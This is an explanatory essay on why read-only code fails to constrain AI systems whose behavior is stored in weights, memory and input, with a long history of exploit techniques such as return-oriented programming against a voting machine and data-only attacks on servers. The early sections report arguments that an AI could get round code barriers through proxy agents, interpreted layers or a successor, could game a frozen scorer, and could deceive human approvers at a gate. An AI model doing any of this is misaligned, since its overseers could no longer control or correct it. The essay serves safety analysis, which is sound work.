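# Why read-only code does not constrain AI systems whose behavior is stored in data

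## What read-only code protects, and where an AI system's behavior is stored

Read-only code is a program whose instructions cannot be changed while it runs. Hardware can enforce this by storing the instructions in a chip that accepts no writes. An operating system can also enforce it, as can a signature check that blocks any program whose bytes differ from those its maker approved. Read-only code comes up in discussions of AI safety as a possible safeguard, because an AI that cannot alter its own program might be unable to make itself more capable or remove the restrictions its developers gave it.

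How much this protection helps depends on how much of the system's behavior is determined by the program's code. Everything else that a program reads or writes is data: files, variables, text and, in a neural network, the weights. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the network turns input into output. Making the code read-only does not prevent changes to the data. In a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the program is far smaller than the data.

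### Three forms of the proposal

The simplest version of this safeguard makes the AI's own program read-only. AntonTimmer raised the idea on the forum LessWrong in a question titled *Unchangeable Code possible?*, out of concern that an AI might improve itself very fast by rewriting its own code. One commenter replied that immutable code is easy and common in production systems, which keep whatever has to change in separate storage, but that the barrier between code and data is weaker in AI. Another wrote that some writable storage and an unchanging set of rules are enough to build an interpreter, a fixed program that carries out whatever its data describes. The system is then, in this commenter's view, in effect running changeable code. Others doubted that the safeguard addressed the concern at all, since an AI able to write a better program could write a separate successor without changing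 its own code.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro considered the same safeguard in a 2008 talk (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He imagined operating-system barriers around the machine code of a goal-seeking AI and predicted that a capable enough system would treat them as "problems to solve". He argued that giving the system an aversion to changing itself would not reliably stop it either, because it might build proxy agents to do the modified computations, or "an interpreted layer on top of its basic layer", which it could then change freely. His argument is from first principles, not experiments, and it assumes that the AI has a goal which self-modification would serve. But if a system has an interpreted layer from the start, its behavior can change without any such goal or attempt at evasion, because somebody retrained it or because it saved a note.

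Freezing the code would be a real obstacle if a limited AI needed a code change to become generally capable, because it would have to persuade the people who control code changes to allow it. This argument holds only to the extent that gains in ability require changes to the code. That is a factual question, and the sizes of actual programs are evidence about it.

A second form lets the AI learn and change but freezes a set of rules or values inside it. Yann LeCun proposed the best-known design of this kind while at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that computes a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the agent acts to keep low over the long run. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training cannot alter it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of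 hard-coded behavioral constraints. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

An essay titled *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* objects that freezing the scorer does not freeze its inputs. Suppose the frozen part includes a neural network that rates how well the people in view are doing. An AI that gets a good score from films of happy people could start editing films, and could find that certain odd textures drive the score far higher than any real scene does. The unchanged rule would then reward something its designers never intended. Freezing the scorer also leaves the critic trainable, and the agent relies on the critic's forecasts when it plans. And if the frozen part reads the AI's internal representation of the world instead of raw camera images, continued learning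 keeps changing what the scorer's inputs mean.

Companies have made stronger promises. In *Lex Fiducia*, Mazzocchetti, the founder of SPQR Technologies, presents an "ethics kernel" that binds AI agents to an immutable charter and is supposed to make misconduct "structurally impossible". Cryptography can guarantee that the charter's text stays the same, but whether an agent's conduct fits the charter depends on whatever part of the system applies the text to cases, which the guarantee does not cover.

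The third form leaves the AI's internals changeable and puts a small, unchanging program between the AI and the world. This gate allows or refuses every action with an outside effect, such as a file write, a network request, a payment or an update to the AI's own weights. It can work whatever the AI has learned, provided that there is no other way out and that the gate can recognize a harmful action from what it sees. How hard those conditions are to meet depends on the adversary. *Provably safe systems* (2023) treats the abilities of current language models, including writing code, reverse engineering, and deceiving and manipulating people, as a lower bound on those of future hostile systems. If a gate relies on human approval, such a system could therefore get a harmful action through by deceiving or manipulating the approver. Researchers have tested several gate designs on assistants that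 read untrusted documents.

### Code and data in one memory

A computer represents both instructions and numbers as patterns of bits, and a pattern acts as code only when the processor fetches it as its next instruction. The earliest large machines kept instructions physically separate from data. The Harvard Mark I calculator read its instructions from a paper tape, and operators programmed ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, with wires and switches.

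The stored-program computer put code and data in one memory. Historians usually trace it to the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which circulated under John von Neumann's name in 1945. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) describes the motive as mostly practical. Von Neumann expected the data of interesting problems to need a very large memory and the code to need little, so using one mechanism for both made the machine simpler. Because the machine treated programs as data, programs could also modify, move or generate other programs, as the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* explains.

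That same 1945 design had partial write protection. One of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as program or data. Writing to a data word replaced all of it, but writing to an instruction replaced only its address field, so a running program could change the address an instruction used but could not turn a subtraction into a jump. Programs had to be able to change addresses, because that was the only way to end a loop, branch on a condition or step through a list. Later machines, including the one von Neumann's own group built, dropped the restriction. They also gained conditional jump instructions and then index registers, which are small stores holding an address that a fixed instruction reads each time it runs. After that, programs had little need to rewrite themselves, because they could change data to do what the 1945 design did by modifying code.

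ENIAC is an early example of how little a program can lose by being read-only. In 1948 a team working with von Neumann converted it to the new style of programming, with the instructions stored in read-only memory alongside constant data. Haigh and colleagues report that it then ran a complex program with conditional branches, reads from calculated addresses, and a subroutine called from more than one place.

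Engineers now use "Harvard architecture" to mean a computer with separate memories for instructions and data. In the strict version, writing to data memory cannot change the program. Most general-purpose machines have a single memory and get a similar separation from permissions. The operating system divides memory into pages and marks each one as readable, writable or executable. Attackers had long exploited pages that were both writable and executable, because they could write instructions there and have the processor run them. OpenBSD's *Introducing W^X* states that a page in its operating system "may be either writeable or executable, but not both", unless a program specifically asks for an exception. The operating system sets this policy and the processor's hardware enforces it (OpenBSD, 2015).

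The exceptions took years to close. *Mandatory W^X in userland*, on isopenbsdsecu.re, starts the history in November 2000, when PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, prevented programs from making their executable pages writable again. OpenBSD began blocking violations by default in May 2016, and Microsoft added a comparable protection to Windows in February 2017. No general-purpose computer can close the exceptions entirely, because something has to write a new program into memory before it can run, and web browsers translate the scripts on a page into machine code as they go. A well-protected machine therefore still has a narrow, supervised way to let in new code.

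### A frozen loop and two tables

None of these protections applies to an interpreter's data. To the operating system, for example, a Python script is a text file. The processor executes the Python interpreter, whose own code can be entirely read-only, and never executes the page that holds the script. The interpreter reads the script and does what it describes, so editing the script changes what the computer does without altering any of the interpreter's instructions.

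A much smaller interpreter makes the mechanism visible. The loop below works through a row of binary digits from right to left, and it never changes:

```
state = A
for each digit, from right to left:
    find the row of the table for (state, digit)
    write down the digit that the row gives
    state = the state that the row gives
```

The table is data. Here are two of them, side by side:

| State | Digit read | Table 1: write, next state | Table 2: write, next state |
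|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1, B | 0, A |
| A | 1 | 0, A | 1, B |
| B | 0 | 0, B | 1, B |
| B | 1 | 1, B | 0, A |

Take the row of digits 1011, which is eleven in binary. With Table 1, the loop starts in state A and reads a 1, so it writes 0 and stays in A. It reads the next 1 and does the same. Then it reads 0, writes 1 and moves to B, where it copies the last digit unchanged. The finished row, read from left to right as usual, is 1100, or twelve. Table 1 adds one to a number, and state A means "still carrying". (If every digit is a 1, the last carry falls off the end.)

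With Table 2, the same loop on the same digits writes 1001. Each digit it writes records whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and the leftmost is 1 because 1011 has three 1s. This is a parity check, a simple way to catch transmission errors. Each of the four rows has four possible entries, so there are 4⁴ = 256 tables for this loop. An inspector could prove the loop correct and still not know which of the 256 tables it would run.

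No table will make the loop multiply two long numbers, because it passes over the digits once and stores only which of two states it is in. This limit disappears if each row of the table also gives a direction to move in, and the loop can go back and reread what it has written on an endless tape. The result is a Turing machine, the model of computation that Alan Turing described in 1936.

Turing then showed that the table can be frozen as well. A universal Turing machine has one fixed table of rules, and its tape holds a row-by-row description of another machine, together with that machine's input. The fixed rules look up the row that matches the other machine's current state and symbol, make the change it calls for on the copied input, record the new state and repeat. These rules are the loop above, written as a table. They never change, so what the machine computes depends on the contents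 of its tape. An ordinary Turing machine keeps its rules apart from its tape, but a universal machine's tape holds both the program and its input, separated only by a convention about where to look.

### What "universal" leaves out

A system is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation, given the right data and enough memory and time. Universality and stored programs are separate ideas, though later writers often merged them. Haigh and colleagues found few references to Turing's theory in the discussions of the people who built computers in the 1940s.

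Universality concerns only what a machine can compute. A chess computer with a universal processor and a small display could, with other data, work out a tax return, but it could not send the return anywhere because it has no network connection. Universality also does not give a machine a password it has never held, or facts about the world that its inputs do not contain. Real machines have finite memory, and a computation that runs through several layers of interpretation may be too slow to be useful. A universal interpreter also needs the right data to perform a particular computation. If the only data that ever reaches it is one file that its owner controls, it does what that file describes.

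A system that is far from universal can still do damage when its data changes. For example, a program that looks up each loan application in a table and prints "approve" or "refuse" cannot multiply two numbers. But if someone swapped the two words in the table, the bank would lend to the applicants it meant to refuse and reject the others, which could ruin it. A safeguard therefore depends first on which outputs the system can produce and which data selects among them. Universality matters because it removes any general limit on how complex that selection can be.

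### A language model as a fixed program over data

A language model fits the same pattern, and a short formula keeps its parts apart:

output = F(W, m, x)

F is the inference code, the program that multiplies inputs by weights to produce the output. W stands for the weights. The letter m is persistent memory, meaning notes, records or skills that an AI agent saves and reads again in later sessions; a plain chatbot may have none. And x is the input, the text in front of the model at that moment, which includes the user's request, any documents it has opened and what it has itself written so far. (Where the system picks its words partly at random, the random numbers count as part of x.)

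F follows the same procedure for any text. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into lists of numbers. It multiplies these by W in successive layers to produce a score for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The program F can be very short. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) fits all the code needed to run GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, into about 3,000 characters. The transformer, the network design that GPT-2 and its successors share, takes up 600 of them. Carlini remarks that essentially nothing is missing for running any state-of-the-art network "except for the actual model weights", and also that the replies are terrible. The replies are terrible because GPT-2's weights are weak, and improving the program would not make them good.

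*llama3.c fork*, by ryao, documents a single 700-line C file that runs a stronger model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, the weights fill a 31-gigabyte file. If a line of code averages 40 characters, the program is 28 kilobytes, and the weights are about a million times larger. A compressed version with one byte per weight still takes about 8 gigabytes. The same 700 lines run both the base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and the instruct model, which answers questions.

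Size alone is weak evidence about where behavior is stored, because one wrong character in F can reduce every output to noise, and many of the 8 billion numbers may hardly matter. The programs that companies run are also far longer than 700 lines, since they have to serve many users quickly on special hardware, but the extra code mostly makes them faster. Karpathy comments that "Everything else is just efficiency" in *microgpt*, a 200-line Python program that contains the full algorithm of a small language model.

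Those 200 lines include the training loop as well as inference, so training is also a fixed program. It reads the current weights and some examples, and writes slightly different weights. If that program were burned into a chip, the model it trains could still go from producing gibberish to writing fluently, as long as W stayed writable. However, a program written for one network design will not generally run another. Ramos's *Qwen3.5 in Pure C* needed about 1,800 lines for a newer family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, although different authors' line counts are only loosely comparable. Freezing F would therefore block some routes to a better model, but not better weights of the same shape, longer or better-chosen input, or a growing store of notes.

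The three kinds of data differ in how long a change to them lasts. A change in x affects the current task and disappears when the session ends. A change in m affects every later session that reads the altered note. The agent itself usually writes these notes, so a fuller version of the formula would have F return a new m along with its output. A change in W alters the response to the same words everywhere that copy of the weights runs.

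The boundary between code and data depends partly on packaging. Mozilla's *llamafile* bundles the weights and the inference program into one executable file, and a signature check on that file would protect both F and W. So a developer who calls a system's code immutable may mean F alone or both F and W. Either way, m and x can still change, because an assistant that could take no input would be useless.

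The three proposals affect the formula differently. Freezing the AI's program fixes F. Freezing rules inside it adds a constant r, so the output is F(W, r, m, x), but W, m and x still influence how much r affects the output. A frozen gate G wraps the whole expression, as G(F(W, m, x)). Only the gate's guarantee could hold under arbitrary changes to W, m and x, because anything G reliably blocks stays blocked whatever their values. That guarantee depends entirely on how well G distinguishes what to block from what to allow.

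### What read-only code does prevent

This protection works against a limited range of attacks. The first is code injection, for decades a standard way of taking over a computer. The attacker sends a program some input that is really machine instructions, then uses a bug to make the processor jump to them. Under the writable-or-executable rule, the memory page holding that input is not executable, so the instructions never run and the program usually crashes.

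Read-only code also prevents lasting changes to the program. Malicious software that rewrites a program on disk survives a restart. If the program is in read-only memory, or a signature check protects it, a restart restores exactly what the maker shipped. However, a restart does not fix a settings file that has been tampered with or a false entry in an agent's notes.

If F and its surrounding software are read-only, an AI agent with broad access to its own computer cannot delete the lines that log its actions, remove a gate or leave an altered copy of the inference program for its next session. People can inspect that software once and rely on the inspection afterwards. But if the agent can also write and run scripts, it can introduce new programs as text for an interpreter, and the read-only software has to restrict them from outside.

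Even for the processor's own instructions, read-only protection guarantees which ones are present but not the order in which they run. An attacker who can't add code can sometimes chain together short pieces of existing code, a method called return-oriented programming. Security researchers have used it against a voting machine whose designers had put the program in read-only memory.

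## A voting machine with its program in read-only memory

The voting machine was the AVC Advantage, which Sequoia Voting Systems sold to American counties as a 200-pound box on wheels, with buttons under a large printed ballot. In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (2009), Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues report making one of these machines move votes from one candidate to another, although they neither changed its program nor added an instruction to it. (A DRE, or direct-recording electronic machine, records votes straight into computer memory.)

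The version of the AVC Advantage studied had its whole program in three 64-kilobyte read-only chips. Software could not alter the chips, because the hardware ignored writes to them. Votes and other working data went into separate, writable memory. If the processor tried to fetch an instruction from that memory, a circuit interrupted it and the machine stopped with an error message. This strict Harvard design was harder to get around than the protection on a desktop computer, where a program can ask the operating system to make a writable page executable. The AVC Advantage had no equivalent request. Its software also seemed to contain fewer memory errors than the software on some competing machines.

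### A list of places to return to

Programs consist largely of subroutines, which are short procedures that other parts of the program call. Dozens of places in a program may call the same subroutine to print a line of text, for example. When the subroutine finishes, the processor has to go back to whichever place made the call, so before each call the program saves a return address in an area of memory called the stack. A subroutine ends with a return instruction, which makes the processor take the top address off the stack and continue from there.

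The stack has to be writable because its contents change with every call. So even when a program is stored in read-only chips, some of the addresses that determine what it runs next are in writable memory. Normally only the program writes to the stack, and these addresses are correct. But programs often store other data there too, including copies of their input. If a program copies an input without checking that it fits in the space set aside for it, the excess overwrites neighboring memory and can replace a return address. This bug, called a buffer overflow, lets whoever supplied the input choose which instruction the processor runs next.

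If the new address led to injected instructions, the AVC Advantage's circuit would stop the machine. In return-oriented programming, the address instead leads to a snippet of the program's own code, usually a few instructions long, that happens to end in a return. The processor runs the snippet, reaches the return and takes the next address from the stack. The attacker wrote that address too, so the processor then runs another snippet the attacker chose.

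Suppose a read-only program happens to contain two snippets. P adds one to a total and returns, and Q doubles the total and returns. If the total starts at 3, the list P, Q produces 8, the list Q, P produces 7, and the list Q, Q, P produces 13. Only the list differs between these cases, so it works as a program, and the read-only code acts as its interpreter.

Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues develop the idea in *Return-Oriented Programming* by asking how people would write programs if the stack pointer took the place of the instruction pointer. The instruction pointer records the processor's place in the code, and the stack pointer records its place on the stack. In an ordinary program the processor moves to the next instruction automatically, but in a return-oriented program the return at the end of each snippet moves it to the next one, "like the carriage return key on a manual typewriter".

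A gadget is a short piece of existing code that an attacker uses as one step of another computation, such as loading a number from memory or adding two numbers. Some steps need several pieces of code, along with the numbers they work on. Conditional steps are generally the hardest to build. They move the stack pointer forward or back by an amount that depends on an earlier result, so the attacker's program can branch and loop. A set of gadgets that includes these steps can be universal.

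### From library functions to snippets

The idea grew out of an argument about an early version of the same protection. In 1997 a security researcher known as Solar Designer had written a Linux patch that stopped the processor from running instructions on the stack. That June, Solar Designer conceded in *Non-executable stack patch* (1997) that attackers could get around it by returning into existing library functions, and called the patch "by no means a complete solution" to buffer overflows. Two months later, Solar Designer published working examples in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997). They used libc, the standard library that nearly every Unix program loads, which includes a function for starting other programs. The technique became known as return-into-libc. At first it could call only one function, or two in a row under favorable conditions.

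Others extended the technique over the next eight years. Roemer and colleagues credit McDonald with chaining several library calls together on Sun's SPARC processors in 1999, and Newsham and Nergal with doing the same on Intel's x86 processors soon after. In 2005, Krahmer built attacks around short snippets of code.

Even so, Intel and AMD changed their processors to support the writable-or-executable rule. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, gives two reasons why the rule still seemed worth having. Return-into-libc attacks could only call functions one after another, without branching. They also depended on particular functions, which the library's maintainers could remove. According to Shacham, Krahmer's method still had both limits.

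Shacham's technique had neither, because it called no functions and its gadgets could branch. A search of one Linux version of libc turned up thousands of usable snippets, many of which no programmer or compiler had put there. Instructions for x86 processors vary in length and follow one another without separators. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, where "the address" also contains the word "head". If the processor starts reading in the middle of an instruction, it usually finds a different valid one. Someone reviewing the library's source code line by line would never see these instructions.

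Shacham's thesis, which has good evidence behind it but no proof, was that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough snippets for arbitrary computation. To test whether this depended on the quirks of x86, the San Diego group tried SPARC, where every instruction has the same length and none can start partway through another. They found more than 4,000 places where a snippet could end in a 1.3-megabyte SPARC library, and built a set of snippets from it that could perform arbitrary computation. Other researchers extended the method to PowerPC, ARM and other processors.

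The result also applies to signature checks. *Return-oriented Programming*, the 2008 conference slides by Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues, lists code signing and the hashing of program files among the defenses at risk, because both depend on approved code leading to approved behavior. A signature check on a program's file would pass throughout a return-oriented attack, because the file is still the one its maker signed.

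On most computers, though, attackers have little use for a whole program made of snippets. They can use a short list of return addresses to have the operating system make some memory executable, and then run injected code as before. Attackers need the technique more when the read-only protection is stricter. Roemer and colleagues therefore see practical interest in performing arbitrary computation without injected code only on machines where nobody can switch the protection off, and they name the iPhone of that time and the AVC Advantage as examples.

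### Sixteen kilobytes of someone else's code

Buncombe County in North Carolina bought its machines in 1997 for $5,200 each. After the county retired them, Andrew Appel of Princeton bought five through a government auction site for $82 in total. Checkoway and colleagues worked from these machines, without source code, circuit diagrams or unpublished Sequoia documents. They spent about six person-weeks working out the circuits, read the program off its chips, and developed their attack in a simulator.

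The researchers built a universal set of gadgets from a single 16-kilobyte segment of the program, which held data as well as code. Shacham and the SPARC team had each had about a megabyte to work with. The search was easier on this machine because almost any string of bytes is a valid series of instructions for its Z80 processor. To show that the set worked, the researchers wrote a standard sorting program as a list of gadgets and ran it on the real voting machine, which printed some numbers, sorted them and printed them again.

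They needed a bug to get their list onto the stack. Much of the software seemed to handle data from memory cartridges safely, but they found a buffer overflow in a program that read one type of auxiliary cartridge. Elections did not normally involve this program, but someone at the machine could start it. An oversized entry in a file on the cartridge overwrote data that controlled where the processor went next. From then on, the cartridge's contents determined which pieces of Sequoia's code ran and in what order.

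The vote-stealing program was short, just over 3 kilobytes, because it used the machine's own voting routines for nearly everything. Voters and poll workers therefore saw the usual displays. Once the polls closed, the program moved half of the second candidate's votes to the first and changed the individual vote records to match. It then returned control to Sequoia's program, which printed the official results. The machine's consistency checks found nothing wrong, and there was no paper record to compare with the totals.

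The attack worked the first time the researchers tried it on the real machine. The project took them less than 16 person-months, and they estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000.

An attacker also needed physical access. According to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Take Over Electronic Voting Machine with New Programming Technique* (2009), a few minutes alone with the machine on the night before the election would be enough. Polling places often left machines unattended for days, so this condition was realistic for one machine but harder to meet across a whole state. Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues examined a later version of the machine under a court order. *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine* reports that New Jersey used about 11,000 machines, and that shifting a statewide result by 1% would require tampering with 550 of them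 and shifting 20% of the votes on each.

The read-only chips did limit how long the attack lasted. The attacker's list was in writable memory, so a real restart would erase it and bring back the original behavior. The researchers therefore had to make the machine look switched off overnight while it kept running on its battery. Appel and colleagues demonstrated an attack without this weakness by replacing one of the chips with another containing a fraudulent program. Their program would have kept stealing votes in every later election until somebody checked the chip.

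### Whether the bug was to blame

Correcting a programming error would have prevented this particular attack, as a defender of read-only code could point out. If the cartridge program had checked the length of its input, the list would never have reached the stack. Not every overflow gives an attacker control, either. Appel and colleagues found a different overflow in the later version, but they could only use it to crash or restart the machine.

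But the circuit that stopped instructions from running in writable memory was only useful if the program had a bug, because a program without errors would never send the processor there. Code injection needs a bug just as code reuse does, so the presence of a bug can't excuse the failure of a protection meant to limit the damage from bugs. From the start, Solar Designer had advised people to fix the overflows they knew about and use the Linux patch as an extra layer against the others. In a short FAQ from 1998, Solar Designer answered yes to whether attackers could bypass the patch, whether it was still worth using, and whether people should fix known overflows as well.

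A fair way to judge such a layer is by what an attacker can still do after finding a bug. On the AVC Advantage, an attacker could run any computation that fit in memory and operate the displays and cartridges, so the circuit prevented almost nothing that a vote thief would want to do. It did make the attack harder, because the attacker had to build a programming language from fragments of existing code before writing the program. It also worked for a long time. Checkoway and colleagues say that their attack would have been impossible without return-oriented programming, which came two decades after the machine's design.

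This machine's record gives little reason to expect that every error would be corrected in advance, which would have made the circuit unnecessary. The later version had almost 130,000 lines of source code, counting comments and blank lines, and Appel and colleagues found at least two bugs that an outside testing laboratory had missed. One came to light in New Jersey's presidential primary of February 2008, when dozens of machines reported more votes in one party's primary than the number of voters who had taken part in it. That bug was unrelated to security, but the certification process that missed it was also supposed to catch dangerous bugs.

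The objection is right that the voting machine differs from an interpreter. Sequoia's designers meant only the program itself to change the list of return addresses, and an outsider could change it only because of the overflow bug. Fixing that bug would have restored the machine's intended behavior. A Python interpreter that runs a hostile script is already behaving as intended, so there is no bug to fix.

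Some defenses protect the order of execution directly. One loads code at random addresses, so an attacker does not know which addresses to put on the list. Several early proposals relied on detecting suspicious use of return instructions, but in 2010 researchers defeated them with a variant of the attack that used no returns. Roemer and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity, which restricts a running program to the execution paths its programmers intended.

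### Repairing a program that nobody can rewrite

The AVC Advantage's hardware design dates from the early 1980s. Appel and colleagues put the machine's introduction at around 1987, while Verified Voting's *Sequoia Voting Systems* gives 1990. Voting machines can stay in service for twenty or thirty years, so Edward Felten, one of the researchers, concluded that they "must be secure even against attacks that were not yet invented".

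Read-only chips make a program harder to correct, because the protection that keeps an attacker from changing it also keeps its maker from correcting it remotely. Each new version required new chips in every machine. After some practice, Appel could pick the lock, swap a chip and close the machine in under seven minutes. At that pace, replacing one chip in each of New Jersey's 11,000 machines would take nearly 1,300 hours, not counting the time to write, test and certify the correction. Sequoia issued several new versions over the years. UC San Diego noted that the machines in New Jersey and Louisiana might no longer have the overflow, but that they might be open to similar attacks because they had the same architecture.

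Software can rewrite flash memory, unlike read-only memory, and later machines used it to store the program of a second computer for audio ballots. Appel and colleagues replaced that program by inserting an ordinary audio-ballot cartridge, and found that a hostile version could copy itself onto other cartridges and spread from machine to machine. An update mechanism that accepted only programs with the maker's digital signature would have blocked this route while still allowing repairs, but Appel's team found no digital signatures on any of the machine's programs.

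The researchers advised against relying on the software. Shacham recommended paper ballots counted by optical scanners, or at least a separate paper record, so that officials could audit the result by hand. Such an audit can expose a false total caused by an overflow, a swapped chip or an honest mistake, even if the auditors do not know which instructions ran.

Louisiana passed a law in 2021 that requires its next voting system to produce a paper record of each ballot, but the state has not yet bought that system. The Louisiana Secretary of State's *Review administration & history* still lists the AVC Advantage as the election-day machine. Muller (2026), in *Louisiana courts more voting system vendors ahead of 2028 elections*, reports that the state's machines are 35 years old and that many have broken down for good because nobody makes the parts. Officials were still evaluating replacements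 in December 2026, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026). The state had hoped to start using a new system in 2027 and expected the changeover to take two to three years, so some old machines would stay in use until about 2030.

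## Server programs attacked without changing their code or its order of execution

Return-oriented programming works because a processor accepts whatever return address is on the stack. The main defense against it is control-flow integrity, which checks the address before the processor jumps to it. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) described this defense two years before Shacham published the attack. A tool analyzes a program in advance and maps every jump that the program's design allows in a control-flow graph. When the program runs, it can make only those jumps.

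Most jumps have a fixed destination, so they need no check as long as nobody can change the code. The others take their destination from data. Examples are function returns and a sorting routine's call to the comparison function its caller chose. The tool puts a numeric label at each allowed destination. Just before each of these jumps, it inserts a few instructions that check for the right label at the destination and stop the program if it is missing.

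Labels alone still allow some incorrect returns. If a program calls the sorting routine from two places, both places carry the same label, so an attacker could make the routine return to the wrong one. Abadi and colleagues prevented this with a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses.

A proof for a simplified model of a processor shows that control-flow integrity's checks hold even against an attacker who can write anything anywhere in the program's data memory at any time. But the proof requires that data can't be executed and that the code is read-only, since an attacker who could overwrite the code would remove the checks.

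On standard benchmark programs, the checks increased running time by 16% on average and 45% at worst. The researchers also examined well-known attacks by hand and concluded that control-flow integrity would have stopped most of them. The exceptions included the Nimda worm, which sent web addresses that the server misinterpreted, causing it to launch a command interpreter using only jumps that its design allowed.

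### The check in hardware

Processor makers later built these checks into their chips. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack* describes Intel's version. The processor saves each return address on both the normal stack and a shadow stack that programs cannot write to directly. At each return it compares the two copies and raises an error if they differ, so a list of return addresses like the one used against the voting machine would fail at the first mismatch. A second feature requires calls and jumps with computed destinations to land on an instruction that the compiler has marked. Apple used a different method starting in 2018, according to its *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, attaching authentication codes to addresses so that the processor can detect forged ones.

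Many computers have this hardware but do not use all of it. Linux documentation posted on Patchew (2025) states that shadow stacks exist for three families of processors and are off by default when a program starts. The Fedora Project's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026) proposes turning them on in version 45 of its Linux distribution. Intel processors have had them since the 11th generation and AMD processors since Zen 3, and the proposal describes the slowdown as negligible. Firefox and Chrome are not yet compatible, partly because they generate machine code while they run.

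### One stored number

Control-flow integrity limits where each jump can go, but a program usually has many allowed paths, and its data determines which one it takes. A login routine must be able to open or refuse a session, so control-flow integrity allows both paths. An attacker who changes the stored result of the password check gets a session without causing a forbidden jump. This is a data-only attack, which changes a program's data but not its code or its permitted control flow.

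Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005) that such attacks work on widely used server software, including WU-FTPD, a program for transferring files over a network. Unix systems give every user a number, and number 0 belongs to the administrator, who can read and change everything. WU-FTPD starts with the administrator's rights and switches to a user's more limited rights when that user logs in. One step of a file transfer needs the administrator's rights, so the server takes them back for that step and then returns to the user number it has stored.

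The researchers logged in as an ordinary user and exploited a known bug to change the stored number to 0. At the next transfer, the server took the administrator's rights for one step, then switched back to the stored user, which was now user 0, the administrator. The researchers could then download the system's password file, add an entry that made their user an administrator, and upload the changed file. Throughout the attack, the server ran its original code in an order its programmers intended.

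Chen and colleagues built similar attacks on web, Telnet and SSH servers. On a web server they changed the setting that names the folder of programs visitors may run. On the SSH server, which handles remote logins, they changed a yes-or-no value recording whether the user had given a correct password. For this attack they switched off a checksum test that would have rejected their message, although someone else had already published an attack that passed it. In each case they gained the same rights as an attacker who hijacked the control flow through the same bug.

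These attacks were harder to build than conventional ones. A conventional attacker can reuse injected code against many programs, but a data-only attacker has to learn which values matter in each program. The researchers failed against the mail server Sendmail because they did not know it well enough. The value also has to be in memory when the bug occurs, and the program has to use it afterwards. If WU-FTPD had copied the user number into a short-lived variable before that step, the attack would have failed.

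Chen and colleagues also suggested making settings read-only once the server has loaded them. This would protect some data as well as code, but only data that stays the same while the program runs. The current user's ID, for example, cannot be made read-only along with the settings, because it isn't set until someone logs in.

### A file server as a small processor

Each of these attacks depended on finding a value that controlled something important. In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues studied programs where the bug exposes no such value, and found that in some of them an attacker could still carry out any computation.

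An invented file server about a dozen lines long illustrates the method. In a loop, it reads one network message per round into a fixed-size buffer. For most messages, it copies the message's type into a record and adds the message's size to a running total. For one type, it instead sets the size to a limit that it finds by following a stored address. A counter stops the loop after a maximum number of requests. Nothing in the loop handles passwords or user rights.

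Because of a bug, the server does not check whether a message fits in the space, so a long one can overwrite the neighboring variables. These include the counter and the addresses at which the server looks for the record, the type and the size. An attacker who controls those addresses can make the copying instruction copy a number from one chosen place in memory to another, and make the addition instruction add one chosen number to another. Each message then works like one instruction for a very simple processor, and the attacker can keep the loop going by overwriting the counter.

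Suppose one place in memory holds 5 and another holds 0. Three messages that each add the first number to the second produce 15, so the server has multiplied 5 by 3 although its loop contains no multiplication. When a round also performs an operation the attacker doesn't want, the attacker points it at unused memory. In the paper's own example, the messages make the server go through a list and increase every entry by a chosen amount, a task that is not in its code.

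Hu and colleagues call the method data-oriented programming. They call the copying and adding instructions gadgets, and the loop that lets an attacker run them repeatedly a gadget dispatcher. They prove that three kinds of gadget inside such a loop are enough for universal computation if the attacker can chain them. One kind copies a number, another adds two numbers, and the third follows a stored address to the number kept there.

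The proof builds a Turing machine in the server's memory. The attacker first writes the machine's table of rules there. The gadgets find the right row by adding the current state and symbol to the table's starting address, then reading the value stored at the resulting address. This lookup replaces a conditional jump, so the same sequence of gadgets can run at every step.

The gadgets must meet stricter conditions than those in a return-oriented attack. They must lie on a path that the program is allowed to take, which rules out snippets that start in the middle of an instruction. They must also pass their results through memory, because the ordinary code that runs between them overwrites the processor's registers. But they can be far apart in the program, since the loop eventually reaches them.

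### Nine real programs

To find out how common these parts are, Hu and colleagues searched nine widely used programs, including file servers, the web server nginx, the network analyzer Wireshark and the Bitcoin program bitcoind. They found 7,518 gadgets and 5,052 loops that could serve as dispatchers, but only 1,443 of the loops contained a gadget of the kinds they were looking for. They then ran each program with one publicly known bug, and 1,273 of the gadgets were reachable from these bugs.

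The parts were common, but fewer programs met each stricter test:

| What the researchers established | Programs, out of nine |
|---|---|
| The code contains every type of gadget needed for arbitrary computation | 8 |
| One chosen bug can reach every type | 4 |
| The attack is universal, confirmed on the real program | 2 |
| The researchers built a complete attack | 1 |

The two programs confirmed as universal were Wireshark and the file server ProFTPD. An attacker can send ProFTPD one message at a time, choosing each after seeing the reply to the previous one. With Wireshark, a single hostile file can contain the whole computation, as did the image file that attackers used against iPhones in 2021.

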